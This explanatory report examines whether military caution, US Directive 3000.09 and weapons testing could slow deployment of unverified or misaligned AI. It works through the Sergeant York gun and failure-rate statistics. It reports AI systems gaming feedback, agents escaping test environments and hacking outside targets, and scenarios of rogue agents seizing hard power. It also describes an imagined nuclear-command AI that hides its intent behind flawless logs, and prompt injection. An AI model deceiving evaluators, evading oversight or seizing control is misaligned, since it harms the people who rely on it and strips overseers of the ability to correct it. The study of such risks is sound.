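# Military caution, weapons testing and distrust of autonomous systems as a brake on unverified AI

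## What is military caution about autonomous systems, and why might it matter for AI risk?

Military caution about autonomous systems is the tendency of armed forces to adopt self-directing machines slowly, to test them at length before giving them to troops, and to assume that an enemy will try to jam, fool or break them. Some of this caution is official policy, but much of it is habit among people whose equipment can kill them or unintended targets when it fails.

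The subject bears on AI risk because armed forces hold heavy weapons, protected networks and the authority to order people into action. Some researchers fear that an AI system with aims nobody gave it could one day gain enough power that people could no longer correct it or shut it down. The usual name for that outcome is AI takeover, and a military that depended on such a system might bring it much closer. A military that refused to depend on unverified software would be an obstacle. ("Verified" here means that somebody has gathered good evidence that the system will behave as wanted in the conditions where people will use it.)

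How big an obstacle military caution poses is a pressing question in Washington, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. Vincent (2026) reported the next step on December 2 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Misaligned AI and malfunctions

A misaligned AI is a system that competently pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Ordinary software does what its programmers wrote, including their mistakes. Developers train a modern AI model on many examples instead of writing out its aims, and the model may learn something other than what they had in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the research, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored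 it and went to the old spot. It could still find its way around well, but it had learned to reach the place instead of the coin. In another experiment, people gave feedback on AI systems' answers, and the systems got better at convincing those people that the answers were correct without getting better at producing correct ones.

A system malfunctions when it fails to do what its designers built it to do. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones steered by AI, and outside their operators' control, attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. They had been trained to aim at fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that one drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people who were running for shelter, killing all of them. Although its operators could not control it, the drone was not misaligned in the sense that matters here,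 because it was aiming at what its makers had trained it to hit and missed.

Engineers can usually reduce malfunctions by running more trials and fixing what breaks, but making a misaligned system more capable may make matters worse, because it gets better at pursuing whatever aim it has. Imagine an army that trains an AI to keep its units supplied and scores it on readiness reports. If the AI sends shells to the wrong depot because it misread a spreadsheet, that is a malfunction. If it learns that the surest way to score well is to make the reports look good, and does this skilfully while the depots run empty, it is misaligned. The distinction is not always this clear. The coin agent's makers, for example, could fairly have called its behaviour a bug.

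Mild misalignment of this sort is common, but experts disagree about whether it could grow into a takeover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 experimental studies of traits that such a scenario would need, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It rated the overall case "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, chiefly that laboratory set-ups may not resemble real use. The rating does not mean that the risk is small. The studies also cover systems only up to mid-2025. Since then, AI companies' agents have broken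 out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, which makes the concern more concrete but doesn't settle whether a takeover could happen.

### Weapons, advisers and agents

People who argue about "military AI" are often talking about quite different arrangements.

The oldest is autonomy in a weapon. Under the US definition, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The capability is older than the debate about it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that the Patriot air defence system, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once its operators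 switched that mode on. It ran on expert systems, which follow rules that specialists have worked out in advance. A Patriot battery can do terrible harm by mistake, but it has no goals of its own.

Some military AI systems advise commanders but do not fire weapons. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines sensor reports, imagery and intelligence into a shared picture and helps staff work through possible targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. By March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US regional command had it and the Pentagon planned to fund it permanently. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that same month that "humans will always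 make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if they do, they decide from a picture that the software has assembled. For this reason, Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that a person's presence in the process does not remove the danger.

The newest arrangement uses general-purpose AI agents, which are programs, often built around a large language model, that carry out a task by taking a series of actions on computers themselves. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for jobs such as network analyst and data engineer. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how the agents train and operate in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a working environment, where humans check what they do and retrain them. Over time, the humans let them into the Army's part of the Defense Department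 network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, said that none of the agents had strayed and that each starts with tight limits, like a junior human operator. He also said that the command is working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

The categories already overlap. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, covers a product that is both adviser and agent. It is still useful to separate them because most of the rules and public argument concern weapons, while most of the fear of takeover concerns capable general-purpose systems, which may never be part of a weapon.

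### Why a military might empower a misaligned AI

No general would knowingly put a machine with its own aims in command of anything, but a general might do so gradually, without realizing it.

The damage a misaligned system could do depends heavily on where people deploy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of the setting that matter: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what actions it has permission to take. Military settings can rank high on all three. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the most powerful AIs are likely to come from states that want more international influence, so the most capable systems may well be deployed in the most dangerous settings.

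*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how war could lead to the handover. It covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a clash between great powers, though much of the reasoning would apply more widely. Fighting makes delay more dangerous, so a force may deploy a system without taking the time to check its aims. A long war also leaves a state short of administrators and officers, which makes AI an attractive substitute in intelligence, planning and coordination. In these roles, access to internal communications would help the system understand its surroundings, the ability to issue commands would give it more influence over events, and freedom from human approval would let bad behaviour go unnoticed for longer. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and decline to quantify it.

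In a passage quoted in Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes where such dependence might lead. She imagines rogue agents gaining control of an AI company and the development of its future models, at a time when "governments and militaries may fully depend on these systems". The agents could then seize what she calls hard power. They might not need all of it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about human plotters who use AI, notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

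Steckler thinks that such scenarios greatly underrate how hard it is to seize military force. He is more worried that poorly controlled AI in military settings could do large-scale harm well short of a takeover. Others share this concern. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents on an Army Cyber Command project, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, for agents that would navigate an adversary's networks and "neutralize" targets on their own. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that this was "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already knowingly attacked computers that were not their intended targets.

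### What the caution consists of

"Military caution" is a loose phrase for at least three things, and they need not rise and fall together.

Part of military caution is cultural. It reflects what pilots, gunners and staff officers are willing to trust, and which careers and traditions they want to protect. Maven met some of this caution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the politics of AI rules, quotes a Bloomberg report that US operators "started out skeptical about AI" and later became the people developing and using the system. Its first trial with XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Culture also includes inertia, which an outsider can mistake for prudence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to wider use of such tools was data that individual units keep in their own spreadsheets and slides. Inertia of this kind slows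 safe and unsafe AI systems alike, and a determined defense secretary can override it by order.

Formal testing and approval, by contrast, give particular officials the authority to reject a system. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. One requirement, as the department summarised it, is proof of performance, reliability and suitability "under realistic conditions". Applying the policy involves test ranges, evaluators and senior officials who must sign off. The strength of this check depends on whether the evaluators and officials have the time, staff and independence to hold a system back.

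Militaries have to plan for well-funded enemies who study their equipment and feed it false signals or corrupt its training data, whereas civilian companies test their products against accidents and occasional criminals. General-purpose AI gives these enemies new methods of attack, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a website or database that an agent will read, and the instructions turn the agent against its user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these attacks particularly difficult to defend against because the harmful text comes from outside the developer's control. To a commander, a hijacked agent might look much the same as one that is malfunctioning or was misaligned by training, though the cause is different. Officers who expect to encounter hijacked systems may be more willing than most people to doubt a machine that seems to be working.

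### Three possible answers

Military caution may slow the deployment of unverified AI. Unreliable equipment costs lives and loses battles, so commanders have a stronger reason than most customers to refuse a system they cannot predict. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge, contrary to their own hypothesis, that war might make armed forces more wary of new and unpredictable AI and more willing to wait for something dependable. If this is right, there should be cases where militaries wanted a system but delayed, restricted or cancelled it because testers or operators did not trust it.

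Another possibility is that caution holds in calm periods but erodes when war or rivalry makes delay seem dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, says that when one country develops a new military capability, others feel they must match it, and the competition creates pressure to cut corners on testing and oversight. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer used similar reasoning, answering calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". If so, we would expect waived rules, smaller test staffs and shorter trials wherever the pressure is greatest, which is also where a mistake would matter most.

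The last answer is that military testers look for the wrong kind of failure. They check whether a system works, whether it is safe to handle and whether an enemy can defeat it. A capable misaligned AI might pass all of these tests by behaving well while it was being examined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an imaginary AI in a nuclear command system that produces flawless logs and follows every visible protocol while its internal processing tends towards launch. On this view, even strict, independent and well-funded testers would approve the system.

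## What do the US rules on autonomous weapons require, and what do they leave out?

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the closest thing the United States has to a rulebook for weapons that choose their own targets. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current version on January 25, 2023. The directive is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

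The directive sets standards for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires extra approval from top officials for some of the autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, explains that the directive neither bans fully autonomous weapons nor requires a person to control every weapon by hand. People often assume it does one or the other.

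### Standards for all covered weapons

The best-known standard is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can change with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. A commander might meet the standard by deciding when, where, how and why to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

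The standard is vague because it has to cover both a ship's crew with a missile seconds away and planners choosing a building to bomb next week, who have far more time to deliberate. But that vagueness leaves testers little to measure.

The standards for performance are more concrete. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. It has to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to see what it is doing and know how to switch its functions on and off. If it contains AI, it must also follow the department's five ethical principles for AI. One of these, "governable", calls for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

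The Department of Defense defines failure broadly in the directive's glossary, as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists include human error, bad code, jamming, decoys and supply-chain tampering. A weapon that competently pursued the wrong aim would arguably count as failing to perform as intended, but none of the listed causes describes it. The directive comes closest to covering this case where it requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior".

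### Two approvals by senior officials

An autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

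"Formal development" starts only after a programme has matured its technology and passed a preliminary design review. "Fielding" means putting a weapon, even a prototype, into operational use, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A team can therefore build and try out an early version before any senior official has reviewed it.

Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and limits the chance and consequences of failure. They must also check that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

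Before a weapon is fielded, the programme must have demonstrated that its controls, training and doctrine let people use the weapon with appropriate judgment. The weapon must be protected against tampering and hacking, its reliability and effectiveness must have been tested, and the full legal review must be complete. The programme must also have monitoring in place for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could lead to failure, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, though this helps only if someone notices the behaviour.

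Under the directive, the amount of testing should match the harm that a mistaken attack or a hijacked weapon could do. The directive does not itself set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of them. How strict the review is in practice depends a good deal on who holds these posts.

An approval covers the weapon that the officials reviewed. A modified version needs a new review, again before both development and fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" enough to put it outside the earlier approval. A patch that tidies up the operator's display would presumably not count. A new image-recognition model that adds lorries to a weapon approved for tanks probably would, because it changes the targets. It is harder to say what should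 happen when engineers retrain the model on fresh data and leave the target list alone. The weapon may now behave differently in ways that nobody planned, but someone has to decide whether the difference is substantial. (Changes that need no new approval still need testing, which is a separate problem for software that changes every week.)

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in "cases of urgent military need" if any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman asks. The one-sentence provision doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date or require anyone to carry out the review later. The directive's separate testing rules still apply, at least on paper. If war erodes caution, the waiver is an obvious place for that to happen, since the deputy secretary works for the defense secretary, who may be demanding the weapon.

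### Exemptions, and two invented weapons

Four uses are exempt from senior review, though the weapons still have to meet the general standards:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only equipment as targets, not people.
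- Autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or self-driving vehicles and vessels, with the same limits on supervision and targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Electronic jamming would be an example.

The directive includes a flow chart to help programme managers work out whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose the Navy wants a gun for a crewed ship that detects incoming missiles and fires at them automatically while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. The gun is autonomous because the sailor does not pick out the missiles. But it qualifies for an exemption because the sailor supervises it, it shoots at equipment, and it protects people from an attack too fast for them to handle. The Navy can skip senior review and follow the ordinary rules for buying weapons, as long as it documents why the exemption applies.

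Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to a ten-kilometre square, searches for one model of enemy tank and destroys any it finds without checking with its operator. The drone counts as autonomous even though the operator chose the model. Under the glossary, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of tanks but not a particular model. None of the exemptions applies, because the drone attacks rather than defends, and it kills. Unless an earlier approval already covers the drone, the Army needs the three signatures before formal development and again before fielding.

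The drone would instead be semi-autonomous, and need no senior review, if an operator picked out one tank formation and the drone could pursue only that formation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives a hypothetical case that is harder to classify. A swarm is launched at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether they would then be choosing targets that no operator had selected.

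A weapon's classification also depends heavily on how the military intends to use it, rather than on what the weapon can do. The defence company Anduril makes a drone called Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous. To limit abuse, the directive counts a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous, and it bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a non-exempt way without specific approval. Still, the only difference between the two categories may be a software setting and an order, neither of which an outsider could see.

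### Is there a human in the loop?

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", which usually means a person who selects or approves each target before a weapon attacks it. Its senior review exists to approve weapons that can attack without a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text doesn't contain it either.

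In June 2026, however, a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is wrong about the directive, though it may be accurate about what US forces have done so far. The official may also have used "in the loop" loosely, to mean that a person decides to send the weapon out and answers for the result. But most people would not expect the phrase to cover the Army's imaginary tank-hunter while it spends an hour choosing whom to kill, and under that loose meaning it does.

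### What the directive does not cover

The directive excludes some weapons because they have no autonomy, such as unguided shells and missiles that an operator steers by laser or wire. It also excludes unexploded ordnance and mines, even though a mine goes off without anyone choosing its victim. The exclusions that matter most for AI are cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon.

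When the 2023 revision came out, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for it, explained to reporters why it excluded cyber systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that he believed the 2012 version had excluded them too. He said other policies governed these systems and the department saw no need to add a requirement in the revision. Those policies may well be strict, but an AI agent that attacks enemy networks, like those in the ECHOTRIBBLE project, would not need the three signatures that a tank-hunting drone needs.

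Software that gives advice is also outside the directive, unless it is part of a weapon system. Maven Smart System, for instance, does not need an under secretary's approval under Directive 3000.09. Neither does an unarmed surveillance drone that decides where to look. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive would classify what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. If an agent plans the strike, picks the drone and passes it a target, each weapon might look semi-autonomous even though much of the autonomy is in the network directing it.

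### How often has anyone used the review?

There are no public figures for how many weapons the officials have approved, refused or excused by waiver. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* found officials much less willing to talk after the 2023 revision. One said in August 2023 that "we have started" the process but that the details were classified, and a spokesperson declined the next month to discuss any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

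The years without a single review could mean that the directive was working. Designers may have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets to avoid a review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Or there may have been little to review, because the exemptions covered the autonomous weapons that the services wanted and the technology for the rest was not ready. The process may also have been so unclear that programme managers avoided it. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision turned an "amorphous" review into a procedure that people could follow, without adding major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the outlet that he thought the revision was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". If confusion held autonomous weapons back, it acted as a brake on them whether or not they were safe.

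The two versions are otherwise close. A Pentagon official called the newer one "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The definition of an autonomous weapon that the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012 refers to a "human operator". The current text has just "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person. The revision spelled out which weapons need review and added the flow chart and the AI ethical principles, which the department had adopted in 2020. It also set up a working group that advises programmes on whether they need a review and supports the officials who conduct it. The group includes a representative of the operational test office, which independently assesses weapons for the Pentagon.

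Congress should know more than the public does. Since the end of 2023, it has passed laws requiring the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and give notice of any waiver. The reviews may therefore be happening without public disclosure, but nobody outside government can check whether they have ever stopped a weapon. It is also unclear whether any American weapon in service should have gone through a review. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, and of no statement from the department denying it.

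### The order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broad order to speed up the use of AI in national security. Section 3(a) requires Hegseth to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The update is supposed to make the military adopt AI deliberately and choose systems that "respect the chain of command". It must also follow the memorandum's general policy, which is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while making AI reliable, steerable and controllable. The order does not specify which parts of the directive to change, so an official could use it to justify cutting the senior review or extending the directive to AI agents.

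The 2023 directive still seems to be in force. News coverage up to December 2, 2026, three months after the deadline for an update, mentions no new version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have revised the directive without publishing the new version, since the law requires it to inform the defense committees but not the public.

The deadline worried Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona who served in the Marines. Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions on June 12 and asked for answers within two weeks. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, or AI targeting advice, from causing friendly fire, and what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether the department had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and which staff were working on civilian harm. An adversary could trick a hastily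 fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, he argued, and the ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to the United States. He asked whether the department had studied this danger and how it was weighing the danger against speed. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS about a week later.

Horowitz, who has since left government, told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive concerned him less because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have good reason to refuse weapons they cannot predict. But a military can insist on reliable weapons and still hand them more and more decisions, and this becomes more tempting as the weapons perform better. Horowitz seems to have seen reliability and human judgment as separate matters. He thought Congress could make a difference by passing a law that keeps people central to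 decisions about using force.

### The Senate's attempt to make it law

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already drafted a similar provision. On June 10, five days after Trump's order, it finished its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The committee vote was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The draft would write the directive's existing review process into law, so a defense secretary could not abolish it by issuing a new directive.

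The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft's other provisions. Weapons would have to allow supervision by operators, include ways to intervene or stop an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. A new repository would collect system failures, near misses and unintended behaviour. This could be one of the more useful provisions for catching misaligned AI, because odd behaviour that one unit dismisses may look more serious when five others have reported it. The draft also bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting.

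NOTUS found that the bill still does not detail what human judgment would look like. Its list of required features adds some detail, but mainly about what the equipment must allow people to do. A weapon could have a stop button, a monitoring feed and full records, and its operator could still approve everything it proposed.

The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Most of the language comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts from another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language into the draft, so support for some kind of legal check extends beyond the Democrats.

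The bill then stalled in the Senate. According to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which tracks it as S. 4784, a motion to move towards debate got 50 votes to 46 on July 14, short of the 60 it needed. Senators were still trying to bring the bill up on July 27. The House passed its own defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the matching spending bill, still cited S. 4784, and in December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed no text agreed between the two chambers. The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons therefore appear to have been only a proposal in early December 2026.

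## How are weapons tested, and does a bad result stop them?

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing for autonomous weapons. The testers belong to a much older system that also tests radios, rifles and aircraft carriers. A few of them can stop a weapon, but many can only report what they found, and someone else decides whether to buy it anyway.

### From requirement to fielding

Suppose the Army's imaginary tank-hunting drone costs enough to count as a major programme. The Army first specifies how far the drone must fly, how often it must recognise the right tank and how long it must run between breakdowns. Programme staff and testers then draw up a master test plan. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a study by Congress's audit agency, explains that the operational test office must approve this plan for any programme on its oversight list, and later the detailed plan for operational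 trials. The office can delay a programme by withholding either approval, but it rarely does so formally. From fiscal 2010 to 2014 it approved 620 plans and disapproved 14, though much of the arguing happens before anyone submits a final draft.

Developmental testing comes first. The manufacturer, government laboratories and the programme's own engineers check the drone against its technical specification, usually in controlled conditions. If it does badly, the programme manager can delay it, and the acquisition official above the manager can block it from moving to the next stage. Both are also responsible for its cost and schedule, so they have reasons to let it continue.

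Safety engineers meanwhile work through MIL-STD-882E, the department's standard method for handling hazards. They list the ways the drone could accidentally hurt people, wreck equipment or damage the environment, then grade each hazard by severity and probability to get its level of risk. The standard also sorts software by how much control it has, and reserves the closest scrutiny for software that can set off something dangerous before anyone could step in. It sets no level of danger at which a programme must stop, although people often call the process safety certification. Instead, higher risks must be accepted by higher-ranking officials. A programme manager can sign for a medium risk, while a high one goes to the service's top acquisition executive. The Army's test command has firmer control, because soldiers can't take part in a trial until it has issued a safety release.

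Army engineers must also approve the drone as airworthy before it can fly. They assess whether it will stay in the air and under control, but not whether it can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers take over from the engineers and use the drone in a mock battle against people playing the enemy. The Army's own operational test agency runs the trials while the operational test office watches. Evaluators judge whether the drone is "effective", meaning soldiers can accomplish the mission with it, and "suitable", which covers reliability, maintenance, training and safety. These trials come late because they need drones like the ones the Army will buy, and a factory has to build a small batch of those first.

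The U.S. Code bars a major weapon from going beyond this small-scale production until initial operational testing is complete, but the weapon does not have to pass. The operational test office (DOT&E) sends its findings to the defense secretary and Congress, and the acquisition official then decides whether to order full production. The Army decides separately when to release the drone to its units, and it can do so early if commanders say they need it urgently. DOT&E (2010) explained that rapid fielding can put a system into combat before its initial operational test, in which case Congress requires a report from the office.

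A cheaper or more hurried version of the drone might miss much of this testing. The Pentagon has a fast track, the "middle tier" of acquisition, for prototypes and quick fielding. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the operational test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026. Hegseth had sharply cut the office's staff the year before. Staff told GAO (2026) that the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

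### The Sergeant York gun and the independent test office

Until 1983, the people who judged operational tests mostly worked for the services that wanted the weapons. In June of that year, GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* warned that officials under pressure to keep programmes moving were not giving test results enough weight. The data sheets sent to Congress left out results and known weaknesses. Congress created the operational test office that September. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025), a watchdog group's fact sheet, traces the decision to two embarrassments, the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and an Army air-defence gun called the Sergeant York.

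The Sergeant York was a pair of 40-millimetre guns on an old tank chassis, with a radar and a computer to aim them. It was meant to protect troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion and wanted them quickly, so it started production before finishing development and put off much of the testing. It had some grounds for doing so. The main parts were already proven, so only fitting them together seemed to remain, and the contractor, Ford Aerospace, had agreed to fixed prices and an unusually broad warranty.

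Fitting them together was the hard part. Henry Connor, a GAO official, told senators about one early durability test (Connor (1984)). The Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive the gun 4,000 miles. It ran out of time after about 3,600 rounds, and parts broke so often that the gun covered less than 300 miles. The data sheet for Congress noted only that there had been fewer test events than planned.

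GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes how the contract made the gun program harder to stop. The Army could buy the guns at good prices if it ordered by set dates, whatever the tests had shown by then, and officials did not want to lose those prices. They had ordered 146 guns before anyone tested one under realistic battle conditions. In September 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger withheld further production money until such a test took place.

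Two sets of tests followed in 1985, and they gave very different impressions. One measured the gun against its contract, and it met 141 of 163 specifications. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. For example, the system that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between breakdowns, when the contract called for 260. A reader who saw only the total might have thought the gun was nearly ready.

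The Sergeant York's operational test consisted of 51 valid half-hour trials in which aircraft attacked a friendly force. The Army had decided in advance that the gun would count as effective if the force lost 27 to 36 percent less than it did when protected by the older Vulcan gun. In the trials, helicopters could stay outside the Sergeant York's range and fire on the troops it was supposed to protect. The gun was also ready for use at most 64 percent of the time, while the requirement was 90 percent.

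Army evaluators disagreed about the test results. One Army test centre found the gun ineffective. A second agency excluded some trials in which it judged the aircraft had posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had met the standard. The Army secretary's office issued the Army's official verdict that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan. The new operational test office looked at the same data and called the gun a marginal improvement that did not protect the troops. Weinberger accepted that view and cancelled the programme on August 27, 1985, after 64 guns had arrived.

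The test office's finding was only one reason the Sergeant York was cancelled. Time reported that Congress had already made the gun's funding depend on Defense Secretary Weinberger certifying that it met its contract, and that a senior congressional aide thought Weinberger had to cancel it to keep any credibility with Congress. By then the Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion. The finding gave Weinberger grounds to cancel that did not come from the Army, which wanted the gun. Without it, he would have had only the Army's official view and a scorecard showing 141 passes.

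The president appoints the office's director, and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary, who may comment on the reports under *10 USC 139*. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after a dispute over how realistically the Army had tested the Bradley fighting vehicle's ability to survive attack. But GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) stated that the office cannot guarantee that only proven weapons go into full production. Its influence depends on people reading its reports, which is why the Office of Senator Warren (2026) objected in a letter when the annual reports disappeared from the testing office's website.

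### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the Army's drone attacks the wrong vehicle with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a mistake is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such runs, testers can calculate the highest plausible p, which by convention is the value that gives this result a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

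By the statistical rule of three, 100 runs without a failure put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 percent. Getting the bound under 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure, or about 470 if there is one failure. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

These numbers are large by the standards of weapons testing. Even if the Sergeant York had passed all 51 of its trials, a failure rate of nearly 6 percent per trial would still have been plausible. MIL-STD-882E suggests calling an accident "improbable" when its chance is below one in a million, and showing that by testing alone would take about three million trials without an accident. So engineers rely on other evidence, such as the reliability of individual parts and an analysis of how they could fail together. That works better for a gun turret than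 for a neural network, because nobody can identify the part of the network that recognises tanks and look up its failure rate.

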